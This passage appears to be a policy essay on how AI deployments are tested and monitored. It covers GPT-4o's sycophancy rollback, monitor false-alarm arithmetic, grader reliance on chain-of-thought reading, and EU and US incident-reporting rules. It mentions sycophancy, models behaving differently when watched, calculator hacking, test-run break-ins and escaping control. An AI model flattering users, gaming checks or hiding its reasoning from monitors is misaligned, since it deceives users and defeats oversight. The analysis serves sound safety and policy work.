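Unlike most of the police forces, OpenAI withdrew its system within days, but its staff began their two days of close monitoring only after the update had reached everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of users over that weekend, staff would still have had millions of people to monitor and would probably have seen the same problem.

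### What OpenAI changed

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. This is the most important change, because testers had noticed something and the old process gave their warning too little weight. It will work only if testers don't feel uneasy about every update. OpenAI could check this by recording each warning and later counting how many of the warnings were right.

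OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. These tests should catch the same failure next time, but not one nobody has thought to test for. The company acknowledged that "our evals won't catch everything" and said that real use helps it spot subtler problems.

Another plan was an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users try some models before launch and comment on them. Volunteers can describe a problem in detail, but they are probably keener on the product than most people, as the civil servants who tried Copilot may have been. A random group is still needed to measure how common a problem is.

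In its first account, the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with replies that people enjoy at first and later regret. But long-term satisfaction still measures approval, and someone can be satisfied for years with an assistant that never tells them they are wrong. Measuring benefit would mean checking outcomes, such as whether people who asked for help with a decision were glad of it months later, or whether a tutor's pupils passed their exams.

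OpenAI also said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. Announcements make monitoring easier because users who notice odd behaviour can connect it to an update.

### What monitoring can count

Once everyone has the new version, there is no comparison group left and the developer has to rely on monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, divides monitoring into six kinds.

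| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | A gap that experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Often no reliable record of the right answer |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little knowledge of who the users are or what they intend |
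| Security | Attacks and misuse | Models that behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws and rules | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Harms too thinly spread for anyone to report |

The survey draws on 87 papers and three workshops in spring 2025 that included about 200 outside experts. It lists what practitioners find hard, so we cannot use it to estimate how many failures go undetected because of each gap.

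Many of the gaps in monitoring exist because harm happens outside the conversation. A log shows that a model suggested stopping a medicine, but not whether the user stopped taking it. It may show a request for an email that convincingly imitates one from a bank, but not whether the user was a fraudster or a security trainer. When another company builds the model into its own product, the developer may not see the conversation at all.

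User feedback doesn't reliably fill these gaps. One workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, which would make a system look worse than it is. Thumbs-up ratings, by contrast, made the GPT-4o update look better than it was. Users also may not report a problem because they never discover that a confident answer was wrong, or because they enjoy the model's flattery.

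Incident databases have similar problems. Rao and colleagues report that each database uses its own criteria, and a workshop participant said that which incidents get recorded depends heavily on news coverage. An increase in recorded incidents could therefore mean that AI systems are doing more harm, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become more interested.

Harms that are small for each person may never appear in such records. If an assistant's poor shopping advice costs a million people $5 each, the total loss is $5 million, but few of them will notice and probably none will file a report. A staged release could detect this if the developer compared what the two groups spent, because a small average difference is measurable across millions of people. But the developer would need spending data, which conversations don't contain.

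### Checking forecasts against live use

Monitoring can also show how well tests before release predicted a model's real behaviour. Williams and colleagues checked this for three OpenAI models by running the same automated graders on replayed conversations and on real ones. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. They finalised the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the real rates, though they had updated their method after that model's release. Across 60 comparisons, each for one kind of misbehaviour in one model, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

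That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast, such as assuming no change, would get the order mostly right. Better evidence is that when the real rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time across all the kinds tracked.

The "real" rates are also the graders' counts. If a grader misses a type of deception, it will miss it in both the replayed and the real conversations, and the forecast will look accurate. OpenAI had already validated the graders, but they rely on reading the model's chain of thought to detect misaligned behaviour. If a model reasoned less openly, they could miss such behaviour in both sets of conversations.

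The comparison also excludes ChatGPT business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. People planning something harmful may well prefer temporary chats, so the true rate of misuse could be higher than the measured one.

The researchers also searched the live GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They had predicted that no new kind would occur at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more. The best evidence for this method is that it would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But this is a single example of a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran that search.

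### Finding the rare conversation

Serious failures may be much rarer than 3 in 100,000. If one conversation in 10 million ends in catastrophe, a replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. Live monitoring covers far more conversations, but it has to pick out the rare bad ones.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them involve serious harm. A monitor catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so about one alarm in 100 is correct. If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers.

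The total number of alarms is not much use for spotting trends either. If the harmful conversations doubled to 200, the daily total would rise from about 10,100 to 10,200. Chance variation is about as large, so nobody could tell from a single day's total that harmful conversations had doubled.

A second monitor can greatly reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, running it on the flagged conversations would leave about 98 correct alarms and 10 false ones. In practice, the same innocent conversations are likely to trigger false alarms in both monitors, just as the same faces repeatedly triggered false alerts in the police tests.

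False flags can cluster in certain kinds of conversation. GPT-5.2 misclassified some real conversations as tests, and according to Williams and colleagues, many of these seemed to come from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A monitor that suspended accounts based on similar mistakes would repeatedly suspend students' accounts.

Measuring what a monitor misses is harder. In the example, it misses one harmful conversation a day among nearly 10 million that it lets through, so reading a random sample of those would almost certainly not find it. The developer can plant known cases, as the police testers did, by having staff send harmful requests from ordinary-looking accounts and count how many the monitor flags. As with volunteers on a watchlist, the result holds only for cases like the planted ones.

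### What the EU rules would produce

Most of this monitoring is voluntary, but laws are starting to require some of it. The EU's AI Act covers trials before a product is sold and monitoring afterwards. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, changed the Act's timetable and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
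|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | An approved plan for real-world tests of high-risk systems before sale | Wider version since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring of high-risk systems after sale | Formally since 2 August 2026, but see below |
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

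Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company that wants to test a high-risk system on real people must submit a plan to the national regulator. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved. A test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. An amendment extended the article, which already covered high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as policing and recruitment, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also lets member states set up similar schemes for products such as cars and aircraft.

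The plan has to describe the test's objectives, methods, places, population and duration, so the question would be written down before the results are known, which was largely not done in the London trials. But the Act's definition of a plan doesn't mention a comparison group, a sample size or a pass mark, so a regulator could approve a test that the system can't fail. The time limit also rules out a trial as long as the Swedish breast screening study, which recruited women for 20 months.

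The Act normally requires participants to give informed consent (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 61*). It waives consent for police tests that could not work if people had to agree to them, but these tests must have no negative effect on participants. A trial like London's, in which officers stopped and arrested people, would be unlikely to qualify. Police also register their tests in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see, so outsiders could not compare a force's plan with the results it later announced.

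Once a system is on the market, Article 72 requires the provider to follow a monitoring plan and collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. This should produce records of faults and repairs, and perhaps evidence of decline over time. The monitoring is meant to find problems that need correcting, so it may not show whether the system does any good. The provider also doesn't have to collect sensitive operational data from police forces, so the maker of a face-matching system may know little about the stops that followed its alerts.

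Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Article 72 as applicable from 2 August 2026. But the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted an amendment that postponed the sections defining high-risk systems and setting most of their requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The monitoring duty will probably have little effect until those sections apply. The Commission had been due to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

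Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A voluntary template gives companies more flexibility but makes their records less likely to be comparable.

### Fifteen days or seventy-two hours

Incident-reporting laws require a report after something has gone wrong. California's and New York's laws apply to developers of the most advanced models and focus on catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control. New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers.

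OpenAI published its first account of the GPT-4o episode within days of the rollback, and the software developer Simon Willison criticised it as "relatively thin". The company published a fuller account on 2 May, five days after staff had recognised the problem. Willison (2025) was delighted with this one and compared it to a good postmortem of a service failure. A report due in 72 hours would probably look like the first account, and one due in 15 days could look like the second. A law could require both, because regulators need the early report if other companies might have the same fault, and the later one if they want to know why it happened.

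However, neither state's law would probably have required a report about the GPT-4o update, which affected a vast number of people but was not a catastrophe of the kind the laws describe. The EU also requires reports of serious incidents, which draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) defines by the harm they lead to, directly or indirectly. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. A chatbot that slightly encourages many people's worst impulses might not trigger either duty unless someone could trace a specific injury to it.

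Even complete incident reports would not give a failure rate, because they count failures without counting uses. Ten reports from a company with a million users would imply a much higher failure rate per user than ten from a company with a billion. Regulators could easily fix this by asking companies to report their number of users or conversations along with each incident.

A company that monitors carefully will also find more incidents to report. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by reviewing its old test runs, and a developer that had not looked would have had nothing to disclose. Regulators who treat a high count as a sign of carelessness would therefore discourage such searches. They could instead ask every developer how many conversations or runs it checked, by what method, and how many planted cases that method caught.
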